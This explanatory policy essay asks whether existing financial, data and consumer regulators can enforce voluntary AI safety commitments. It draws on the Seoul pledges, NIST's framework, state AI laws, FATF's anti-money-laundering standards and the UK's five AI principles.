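# Using existing financial and data regulators to enforce AI safety norms

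## What soft law is, and how a regulator can give it force

Soft law consists of principles, standards, guidance and pledges that set expectations but do not legally bind anyone. Most of what governments and companies have agreed about the safety of advanced AI is soft law. A company that ignores such a norm may damage its reputation or lose customers, but no court will order it to comply. One remedy, called attachment, is for a body that already holds legal powers, such as a bank regulator, a data protection authority or a consumer protection agency, to take up the norm and apply it with those powers. This requires no new AI agency and, in many versions, no new AI statute. Whether it works depends on which body acts, which power it uses, and how far that power reaches the few companies that train the most capable models.

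### Four examples from AI safety

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The list later grew to 20, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, shows that each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and check its models against them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. No one can enforce these commitments. The government of a company's home country may advise on thresholds and receive details that the company withholds from the public,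 but only "as appropriate". An earlier pledge gave some reason to doubt that companies would keep their word. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the Seoul pledge but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

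The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and does not police companies. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is for voluntary use by organisations of any size in any sector, and NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (set up responsibility and procedures), map (find the risks in their context), measure, and manage. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 act, but the act created no duty to follow it, and NIST cannot fine companies that ignore it.

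Developers have also written rules for themselves, called safety frameworks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes these as procedures that define when a model's capabilities become dangerous and what assessments and safeguards then follow. The Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared three developers' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development or deployment and intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The developer writes the framework, judges its own compliance and may rewrite the text as its understanding changes. Enforcement therefore rests with the company's management and board, except where the law requires a published framework, as in New York and California.

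The newest example dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives, is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

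- technical controls that monitor models during training and deployment, above all for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they reveal.

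The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who look for different things. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing". Unresolved problems go no higher than a committee of the company's own directors. The signatories acknowledged that lawmakers might one day turn the measures into law.

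### What a supervisor does

A supervisor is a public body that monitors named firms continuously, through reports and inspections, as well as punishing breaches. Banking is the standard example. A bank needs a licence before it can open, so the supervisor knows from the start which firms it is responsible for and can set conditions. Once open, the bank has to submit reports. *Financial Regulatory Agencies*, Phillips and Conner's survey of US financial law for the Center for American Progress, gives the example of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to verify their customers' identities, keep detailed records of cash transactions above $10,000 and report suspicious ones to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Examiners also visit the bank, read its files and question its staff. If they find a weakness, they can require the bank to fix it before any customer has lost money.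 Supervisors back these powers with sanctions, which can be large. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over compliance failures that had led to wrongful foreclosures and car repossessions.

American developers of frontier models need no such licence. OpenAI argued for one in 2023, as CSIS notes, but the state laws that later passed require published frameworks and incident reports instead.

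Non-binding documents can also play a role in supervision. In February 2026 a partnership under the US Treasury finished a document that adapted NIST's framework for finance, with 230 controls. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* stresses that banks need not adopt it. It closely resembles supervisory guidance, which is a regulator's non-binding statement of how it expects firms to meet their legal duties. An examiner cannot fine a bank merely for ignoring the controls, but she can ask how else it meets its binding duty to manage risk. The bank has a strong reason to prepare an answer because she will return the next year.

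Texas, by contrast, relies on lawsuits. Under its AI act, in force since January 2026, the attorney general must send a company a notice of violation and give it 60 days to cure the violation before suing. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* reports penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and says private citizens cannot sue under the act. Enforcement therefore starts only with a suspected violation. That may be good enough for a misleading chatbot, but it is much less reassuring for the severe risks covered by the Seoul commitments, because a disaster could be the first provable violation.

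The Texas act gives soft law some weight as a legal defence. Under the clause quoted in DLA Piper (2025), a company may escape liability if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, or with another recognised framework. This gives companies a legal reason to follow a voluntary document, but it also makes the law depend on whoever edits that document. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the profile's parent framework. A similar edit to the profile would change the defence without a vote in Texas.

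Legislators can quickly remove the legal weight they give to soft law. Colorado's 2024 AI act offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and also found and fixed their own violations. Lawmakers replaced the act in May 2026, before it had taken effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) advises companies that had built compliance programmes to keep them as good governance, even though the programmes no longer earn them a defence under the statute.

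### Four routes of attachment

The most direct route is for a legislature to give an existing regulator the new task. The EU did this in its AI Act. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the authorities that already supervise financial firms may also oversee the AI systems those firms use or provide. If they find something relevant to a bank's soundness, they inform the European Central Bank (Borgogno and Perrazzelli, 2025, *From principles to practice*). Because the mandate is explicit, the regulator doesn't have to argue that an existing law covers AI.

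A regulator without a new mandate may still be able to act on an AI developer through one of its suppliers, most obviously the company that rents it computing power. The supplier then serves as an intermediary, meaning a regulated firm through which a regulator tries to influence someone it does not regulate. If the supplier is not yet regulated, a statute must first bring it under regulation. California's S.B. 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the law California passed a year later binds only developers.

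A regulator can also put pressure on an AI developer through the developer's regulated customers. Phillips and Conner propose that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forbid lenders from using third-party credit scores and models built with unexplainable AI. The rule would bind only lenders, but vendors that wanted their business would have to build products they could explain. The pressure on a developer depends on how much it earns from regulated customers. A firm that sells only credit models would have to comply, while a general AI company might stop selling to lenders.

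The last route treats a broken promise as deception. Suppose a developer tells its customers that an outside auditor has tested its safeguards when none has. An agency with power over deceptive business practices, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, could bring a case over the false statement without showing that the safeguards were bad. The developer in effect sets the rule it is held to, and can later withdraw it. An agency has little basis for a case against a company that makes few promises or only vague ones.

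### Six questions for any attachment

Handing a norm to a regulator is easy to propose, and the proposal can fail at several points. Six questions locate them.

1. Authority: does the statute's purpose cover the concern? Legislators gave each regulator its powers for a reason, and the reason sets limits. The US Community Reinvestment Act, for instance, lets bank regulators evaluate how well banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, but Phillips and Conner point out that it does not let them change a single lending decision. A power to keep banks solvent likewise says nothing obvious about a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

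2. Reach: does the power extend to the developer? A financial supervisor can question a bank about the model it uses. Whether it can question the laboratory that trained the model is a separate legal matter, and if it cannot, it has to work through an intermediary.

3. Standard: is the principle precise enough to check? A bank knows whether a cash transaction exceeded $10,000. "Robust" internal controls, the word in the White House accord, are another matter. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but left each company to choose its own. Participants in the discussions behind *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published on the OECD's AI site, made the same point about usefulness, and then went through the difficulties of measuring capability, risk and computing power.

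4. Information and skill: can the regulator get the evidence and understand it? Phillips and Conner want examiners to be able to review source code and the way a firm acquired its data. Access of that sort helps only an agency with staff who can read what they obtain.

5. Consequence: does the sanction hurt, and does it survive in court? Colorado's new act allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026), which a large developer would hardly notice unless the violations ran into the thousands. And even that is on hold. A federal court, acting on a joint motion of the parties, has barred the state's attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period.

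6. Political backing: will the government support the use of the power? In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. When the accord appeared, his vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported. A federal regulator that reads an old statute boldly in that climate risks being overruled by its own government.

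Examiners' skill can partly make up for an imprecise standard. Bank supervisors have long worked with a standard as loose as "safety and soundness" because experienced examiners know what an unsound bank looks like. Few people yet have such experience with frontier models. A regulator new to the field therefore needs a more precise rule than a bank examiner does, and soft law has rarely provided one so far.

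### For and against using existing bodies

The argument in favour is largely practical, since regulators already have the powers, the staff, and long-used procedures for examining firms and hearing their appeals. Phillips and Conner, writing under the Biden administration, listed 11 existing authorities that US financial regulators could apply to AI, and argued that agencies "cannot and should not wait to utilize existing authorities". They called their list a menu that needed further vetting. Some items are modest, such as requiring banks to periodically review their AI systems for suspicious transactions, while others go much further.

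Oscar Borgogno and Alessandra Perrazzelli, both of the Bank of Italy but writing in their own names, think a comprehensive international agreement on AI is unlikely in the near future, and they expect countries that sign the same principles to apply them differently. So they would begin with the authorities that already have mandates, namely financial supervisors, data protection and competition agencies, telecoms regulators and intellectual property offices. In their "bottom-up" proposal for supervising large language models, these bodies first set up a standing forum in each country to share expertise and find out where their mandates overlap. The national forums then work with one another across borders to build common practice without waiting for a treaty.

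Some regulators already coordinate through forums. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum joins the data, competition, communications and financial conduct regulators, and in June 2023 it launched an international network with similar groups from Australia, Ireland and the Netherlands. The Dutch arrangement is more detailed than most, with eight oversight authorities in an AI and algorithm chamber that held ten meetings in a little over a year. But Borgogno and Perrazzelli's evidence consists of meetings, workshops and reports, and they cite no case in which a forum changed what an AI developer did. Coordination can help with skills, since five agencies can share one specialist, but it doesn't give any of them new powers.

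Borgogno and Perrazzelli also acknowledge weaknesses in the bodies they want to use. Agencies under pressure, they write, put their core tasks ahead of exploratory work on new technology. Private firms have more expertise, more computing power and better data, and public bodies struggle to match their salaries. In the worst case, firms notice the gap and take bigger risks because they expect nobody to catch them. The Dutch data protection authority's department for coordinating oversight of algorithms received €1 million in 2023, with a planned rise to €3.6 million by 2026. That would pay for a small, capable team, but not one that could test frontier models on its own.

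Mission drift is a different worry. A bank regulator that takes on AI safety may neglect banks, or it may keep to its mission and treat AI safety as a problem it already knows. The second seems more likely to me. Borgogno and Perrazzelli list the AI risks that concern financial supervisors as dependence on a few suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks and models that nobody can explain. Phillips and Conner list fraud, discrimination, money laundering and threats to the financial system, including cyberattacks. The White House accord singles out cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Only cyberattacks appear on all three lists, so that is where a financial regulator can pursue AI safety while keeping to its own mission. It would have no mandate on biological weapons and little to contribute.

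Enforcing soft law through a regulator also raises the question of whether legislators approved it. Phillips and Conner would use the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on the privacy of bank customers, to require AI audits at every financial institution. The act's broad wording gives them some support, since it tells regulators to set "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" for customer records, and an AI system that leaks those records is a fair target. That support weakens as the purpose of the audits moves away from customer records. The case is weaker still where legislators have considered a duty and dropped it. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's bill required outside evaluation of frontier models but the requirement was removed after fierce opposition, and that California's lawmakers added the same duty in July 2025 and then removed it. A regulator that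 brought it back through guidance would be overriding that choice. An official in Illinois could cite legislative approval for demanding outside evaluation, because lawmakers there kept it as a binding obligation in S.B. 315.

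## Anti-money-laundering standards: non-binding rules that banks must follow

The standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are the best-developed case of non-binding rules that gained force through regulators. The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 to target the profits of the drug trade, and it now also covers terrorist financing and the financing of weapons programmes. Its 40 Recommendations, last amended in June 2026, do not bind any state. FATF (2012) presents them as measures that countries "should implement", adapted to their own legal systems. FATF cannot pass a law, license a bank or fine anyone. Yet nearly every country belongs to its network, and a bank employee in London can go to prison for failing to do something that FATF only urges governments to require.

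### From a recommendation to a bank's decision

Each Recommendation describes something a country should do or make its banks do. Recommendation 10, for instance, covers customer due diligence. A bank should establish who its customer is and who really owns the account, and monitor how the customer uses it. A legislature then writes the duty into national law. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), US federal rules require banks to have internal controls, independent testing, a designated compliance officer, training and continuing customer checks in proportion to the risk. The supervisor uses its usual powers to enforce domestic law, so it doesn't have to show that the Recommendation itself binds the bank.

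Members of FATF and its nine regional sister bodies also accept periodic evaluations by experts from other countries. FATF uses the results directly in its listing decisions, according to Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026). The evaluators follow a common handbook of nearly 200 pages. They rate technical compliance by comparing the country's laws with the Recommendations, then visit the country to judge effectiveness, meaning whether the laws change what banks, police and courts do. The government can dispute the draft before FATF's members discuss it at a plenary meeting. Countries are evaluated only about once in ten years, but in the current round they also receive a roadmap of key improvements to make within three years (FATF, 2025).

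FATF may put a country that does badly on a public list. In October 2024 it added Côte d'Ivoire to its "grey list", formally the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. One of FATF's Joint Groups drafts an action plan in consultation with a listed country's government and meets the government three times a year, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). The Ivorian reforms included stronger supervision of banks, better access to information about who owns companies, and more prosecutions. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that FATF judged the plan substantially complete in June 2026, which allowed an on-site visit, and removed the country from the list on 30 October.

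The "black list" covers countries with more serious weaknesses, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls on governments to impose countermeasures on Iran and North Korea and to require closer checks on business with Myanmar.

The last step is the banks' response to a listing. Grey-listing does not prohibit any transactions, and National Law Review stresses that it does not by itself require a US bank to run enhanced checks on every customer with a link to the country. The EU and the UK tie their rules more closely to FATF's decisions, but each makes its own use of both lists, which Basel Institute on Governance (2025) describes as a complication for banks looking for clear criteria. Supervisors also publicise changes to the lists. India's central bank issues a statement on them, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026).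 The Dutch central bank and markets authority also explain online which extra measures Dutch law then requires, according to a government document in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official record. A bank's compliance officer who reads such a notice may ask customers for more documents, slow their payments or end the relationship.

### How guidance gains legal weight

FATF asks every country to require banks by law to report suspicious transactions. The UK does so in section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which also shows how a non-binding text can gain weight in court.

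Suppose a small café that used to deposit £2,000 in cash a week at a London bank starts depositing £15,000, and the owner cannot explain why. Under *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002), the manager of the café's account must report this if three conditions hold. She must know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that someone is laundering money. The information must have come to her through a business in the regulated sector, which includes banks. And she must be able to identify the person or help to trace the money. The official notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* (2002) describe "reasonable grounds" as a negligence test, so a manager who honestly noticed nothing can still commit an offence by failing to report if the signs were plain enough.

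She must report as soon as practicable, either to the National Crime Agency or to the "nominated officer" appointed by her bank. Reporting to the officer discharges her duty and passes the responsibility to the officer, who can commit a separate offence under section 331 by failing to disclose.

Suppose she decides instead that the café has become popular, tells nobody, and the police later find drug money in the account. The maximum sentence is five years. At her trial, the court "must consider" whether she followed any relevant guidance that a supervisor or trade body had issued and the Treasury had approved. For British banks, the main guidance comes from an industry body, the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG). If she asked for invoices as the guidance advised, and they looked genuine, that counts in her favour. If she never opened the guidance, the prosecution will say so.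 The court can still convict her after considering the guidance. She also escapes liability if she had a reasonable excuse, or if she suspected nothing and her employer had not given her the training that the government specifies.

Under section 330, new wording in JMLSG's guidance gains its special status only after a Treasury minister approves it. JMLSG published changes on 4 February 2026, and Ropes & Gray's *Revisions to JMLSG guidance* (2026) records that ministers had still not approved them on 31 March. Ministers can approve individual paragraphs, which are listed in JMLSG's *Ministerial approval of guidance*. The Texas defence has no such step because it is tied to NIST's latest profile. A legislature that wanted to give weight to an AI safety framework could require government approval for each change. This would be slower, but it would prevent the companies that help to write the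 framework from quietly loosening the law.

Industry guidance also clarifies terms that bank managers need to understand but statutes rarely define. For example, JMLSG's September 2026 revisions clarify what "unusually" means in one of the money-laundering regulations, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *JMLSG publishes revisions to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026).

By 2021, prosecutors had seldom charged anyone with failure to disclose, according to Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase in* (2021). The former attorney general Lord Goldsmith had given an assurance that the offence would apply only where someone had planned or carried out laundering, according to the Law Society's *Prosecution of ‘failure to disclose’ offences*. The Crown Prosecution Service dropped that limit in June 2021, and can now charge an employee without enough evidence to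 prove any laundering.

### What the lists do to a country's finances

Governments respond to the lists. By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112, of which 85 had since made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. It is harder to establish whether a listing also costs a country money, because FATF lists countries with weak controls, and weak controls may put investors off with or without a list.

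The best-known estimate comes from an IMF working paper. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Many other things move capital, from US interest rates to a country's credit rating, and the two economists assembled 2,842 candidate control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. So they used lasso, a method that picks the coefficients β to minimise

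(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The first term is the usual squared error between the actual values yᵢ and the model's predictions. The second penalizes the size of the coefficients, and a larger λ shrinks more of them to exactly zero. Kida and Paetzold ran the method once to find variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then put the variables selected in either run into an ordinary regression. Omitting a variable that influences both inflows and listing would distort the result, and this procedure gives such a variable two chances to be selected.

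The paper found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP when FATF grey-listed a country (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5). Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9 and other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6. By the paper's comparison, only about a quarter of emerging and developing economies had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

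The estimate also depends on how many quarters are counted as part of the event. Counting one quarter either side of the announcement gives a fall of 4.8 per cent, and counting four gives 8.2 per cent. A more basic weakness is that grey-listing observations make up only about 0.7 per cent of the data. Kida and Paetzold used resampling to raise that share to about 2 per cent and still got estimates between 6.3 and 7.5 per cent. This gives some reassurance about the calculation, but the estimates still rest on the same small number of real listings.

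Kida and Paetzold review earlier studies, which disagree widely. One looked at 38 tax havens and found little systematic effect on bank flows. Another used records from the SWIFT payments network and found 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments sent to listed countries. The political scientist Julia Morse found that inflows to banks fell by about 15 per cent, and argued that investors enforce FATF's standards by pulling back from listed countries.

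Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, retested Morse's model. In the final version, from 2024, they point out that gaps in the economic data had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to 10. When they removed the control variables but kept the same small sample, her result barely changed. Still without the controls, they then included all the countries for which they had banking data. Observations rose from 656 to 2,680, and the effect shrank to under 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant harm to portfolio inflows, direct investment or World Bank aid. Dropping the controls is a real weakness, though the small-sample test suggests that they had little effect on the result.

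They attribute this to how banks assess customers. Compliance departments deal with dozens of official lists, some of which conflict, and buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies. FATF's listing of a customer's country adds little to such a profile. On this view, governments reform mainly because they believe a listing will hurt them.

The newest study, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, supports a real but smaller effect. It combines methods like Kida and Paetzold's with a test for a sudden break in the data on the day FATF publishes its decision. Lagarda and Verastegui put the fall in inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and the sudden break at 1.2 to 1.4 points. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss is recovered after a country leaves the list. Their estimates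 are below 7.6 per cent partly because they measure the added effect of the announcement, after banks have already adjusted during the evaluation. Still, the two methods give similar results, so the lower range is safer to rely on. Lagarda and Verastegui also warn that their results concern formal finance and are not evidence that grey-listing reduces money laundering.

### Costs, and FATF's answers

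The partial recovery points to the most familiar cost, "de-risking", in which banks drop whole classes of customer because checking them one by one costs too much. A bank may earn a few thousand dollars a year from a small money-transfer firm and face a penalty of millions if the firm turns out to serve criminals. Closing every such account is a rational response, and it falls on honest customers too. Between countries, the casualties are correspondent banking relationships, in which a large bank makes international payments on behalf of a smaller foreign one. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a persistent decline in these relationships that international bodies have documented since 2015, and think they are slow to return because rebuilding them is expensive. (Politicians can also press banks to drop customers they dislike, which is a separate problem.)

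FATF says its standards never required this. In 2025 it strengthened Recommendation 1 to require controls to be proportionate to risk, and issued new guidance on bringing people into the formal financial system, as FinDev Gateway's *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures* (2025) reports. In June 2026 it changed Recommendation 6 so that sanctions do not block humanitarian aid, according to FATF (2026). It has also had to deal with governments that used anti-money-laundering rules as a pretext to harass charities. US Treasury's *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards* describes a procedure, adopted in June 2025, for assessing and addressing such cases. These changes are sensible, but even with guidance on proportionality, a bank still loses far more by accepting one bad customer than by turning away a hundred good ones.

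Box-ticking shows up in FATF's own ratings. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis quotes a FATF annual report that puts technical compliance above 75 per cent in all major areas of its work. But in the world's least developed countries, assessors gave low ratings to 84 per cent of the outcomes they used to judge whether the systems worked. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* attributes that figure to FATF's president, speaking in October 2026. The two figures cover different groups of countries, so the gap between them is only approximate. Still, passing a law is much easier than training investigators, and an evaluator can confirm the law from a desk. Rich countries have problems too. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite field experiments in which banks offered services to fictitious clients whom researchers had designed to look suspicious, and banks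 in the leading financial powers were among the worst.

A third complaint is that a small group writes the rules. Fewer than 40 countries are full members of FATF, and most of the others take part only through the regional bodies. A contributor to Afronomicslaw, a forum on international economic law and Africa, observes that Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan rank among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy and that FATF has listed none of them. FATF does list some wealthy countries. Monaco was on the grey list until October 2026 and Kuwait joined it in February, though neither is a financial centre on the scale of Singapore.

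FATF has conceded part of this. FATF (2024) announced criteria that give priority for review to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It normally won't review the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. IFC Review's *FATF Financial Action Task Force to halve number of countries* reports that this could halve the number of low-capacity countries on the grey list. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute wanted higher standards for the big financial centres as well. FATF has since invited Jamaica, Nigeria and Kenya to its meetings as guests, set up a strategy group with the heads of the regional bodies in June 2026, and agreed in October on tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, which The Tribune's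 *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) describes. Guests and advisers can contribute to discussions, but only members make decisions. FATF's evaluation of the United States, due to be published in December 2026, will be a better test of whether it treats countries even-handedly.

### The six questions, and what AI safety lacks

The legal authority behind FATF's standard is strong because it comes from national laws rather than from FATF itself. Legislatures passed those laws expressly to stop money laundering, so supervisors who enforce them are not applying an old power to a new problem. Supervisors reach banks directly and criminals indirectly, through the banks. The standard is precise about acts, such as identifying a customer or filing a report, but much looser about judgement, such as how much checking a given risk deserves, so national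 guidance is very important.

Banks must produce information daily, so it is plentiful, but the effectiveness ratings show that countries' skill in using it is uneven. Employees, banks and countries can all face consequences for failing to comply, although prosecutors rarely bring criminal charges and economists disagree about how much a FATF listing harms a country's economy. FATF has been luckiest in its political backing. The G7 founded it, and successive US governments have supported it, including the present one, whose Treasury secretary praised its work in 2025.

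The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for how much capital banks should hold, shows that non-binding standards can work without a blacklist. Its standards also lack legal force until each member writes them into national rules. The Committee publishes assessments of how faithfully members have done so, but it has no grey list. It can manage without one partly because the supervisors and central bankers who agree the standards will also apply them at home.

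AI safety principles lack most of what made FATF's standards enforceable. FATF could name acts that any examiner can verify, while the Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds. FATF could also rely on a bank supervisor in every member state, but most countries have no equivalent for frontier AI developers. The closest parallel is a proposal to make cloud companies check who rents large amounts of computing power. This would let a regulator examine an identity and a transaction, but would reveal much less about whether the resulting model is safe. FATF also took a decade to go from adopting its first Recommendations in 1990 to publishing a list of failing countries in 2000.

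Two differences would remain even if AI regulators caught up. First, money laundering consists of a vast number of transactions, so a system that misses most of them can still be worth having, whereas a single failure of a system for preventing catastrophic AI risk could be disastrous. Second, grey-listing puts more pressure on some countries than others. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those most open to trade and foreign capital. The companies that train the most capable models are mainly in the United States and China, which have the least to fear from a grey list.

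## The United Kingdom's five AI principles and its existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published five principles for AI and asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already held. No statute required the regulators to do so or gave them anything new to enforce, whereas banks follow the Financial Action Task Force's standards because national legislatures wrote them into law. The years since are therefore a good test of how well soft law works when regulators have only their existing powers.

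### Five principles and no new law

Ministers presented the plan in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, meaning a formal statement of policy that often precedes a bill. The five principles build on an earlier set from the OECD:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, while those responsible for it keep identifying and managing its risks.
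- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the people concerned should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI and, as far as the context demands, how the system reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
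- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

Ministers wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot carries little risk when it summarises a long article and much more when it gives medical advice. They thought existing regulators were best placed to judge the risks in their own fields. They argued that a new cross-sector regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the existing ones. They held back from legislating because rigid requirements might slow innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology. In a letter to colleagues, the minister Julia Lopez (2023) also wrote that she wanted to disturb the existing system of regulators as little as possible.

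In the plan's second stage, ministers expected to place a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, once the regulators had some experience and Parliament had time. The UK government explained that a regulator would have to show it had taken account of each principle but could still conclude that its own sector needed no action. Ministers would drop the idea if the voluntary stage worked well enough. The scheme depended on regulators' existing powers, but some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all.

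Two of the white paper's examples show where the approach was likely to work and where it wasn't. The first is a fictional recruitment company that uses software to shortlist job applicants. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, and the company already answers to the equality, data protection and employment agency regulators, so it could learn most of what it needs to know from their joint guidance. The second is the self-driving car. British road safety law worked by licensing human drivers, and no regulator could extend it to software, so Parliament had to pass the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Companies that train frontier models are closer to the second case, because existing law fits them less well than it fits the recruitment company.

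### Plans and money

The government confirmed the approach in February 2024. Jones (2024) reports that it accepted the need for binding requirements at some point, but would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do". Its response to the consultation included a section on possible new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, so the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology knew that the principles might not be enough for these developers. The department also issued initial guidance for regulators that month. *An update on the UK's approach to AI regulation* (Kowalski and Mackenzie, 2024) describes both the response and the guidance.

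Ministers asked the main regulators to publish plans by the end of April 2024, according to Turner, in *UK Gov Announces £100 Million for AI Regulation & Research*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom all did so. The plans were similar. The FCA matched the principles to its existing rules on the treatment of consumers and the responsibilities of senior managers. The ICO said that data protection law already required fairness, transparency, security and accountability. This was somewhat reassuring, since it meant that companies using AI had always been subject to the law. But the principles added little to the existing rules they matched, and regulators had no means of enforcing any principle that matched none.

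The regulators have since done useful work within those limits. The FCA set up a service to help financial firms test AI systems. In 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how AI might unsettle markets, for instance if many firms' models made the same mistake at once. The ICO consulted on how data protection law applies to generative AI, and Ofcom explained to chatbot companies when the Online Safety Act covers them. This work clarifies existing duties but does not require any developer to assess catastrophic risk.

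Funding was also short. The government's response included £10 million for regulators' AI skills and tools, part of a package of more than £100 million, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government publishes response to AI Regulation White Paper* (2024). The UK has at least 13 regulators with remits that touch AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), so an equal split would have given each about £770,000, enough to pay a few specialists for a few years. At the February 2026 parliamentary hearing covered in the Computer Weekly article, the main theme was still the need for more funding and closer cooperation.

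### What four regulators could ask of a frontier developer

Suppose an American company trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and plans to sell it to British businesses and offer it to the public as a chatbot. Under the first principle, someone should test the model, protect it from theft and monitor its risks. The white paper suggests that regulators might require regular tests. Could any of the four regulators make this company run them before release?

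The FCA could act on the company's customers. It can require a bank that uses the model to protect consumers from its errors and to make a senior manager accountable for the model. It could not demand this of the developer, because its powers apply to regulated activities such as lending or advising on investments, and training a model is not one of them. The public chatbot might come closer to a regulated activity if it started recommending pensions. The Society for Computers & Law's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) lists unregulated financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT among the harms that worried MPs.

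The Bank of England, which supervises banks and large insurers, has a similar reach but different concerns. It could ask what would happen if the model failed while ten banks were relying on it, and press those banks to prepare a fallback. The Treasury can also designate a widely used supplier as a critical third party, which puts it under direct oversight by financial regulators, but only for the services it provides to finance.

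Of the four, the ICO comes closest to regulating the developer. Data protection law can apply to a foreign company that offers a service to people in Britain, and the text that developers collect from the web is full of personal data. The ICO could require the company to assess high-risk uses of that data in advance and to keep the data secure, and could order it to stop using data unlawfully. The ICO would have a case if the model revealed strangers' medical records, but not if it wrote working attack code without using anyone's personal data.

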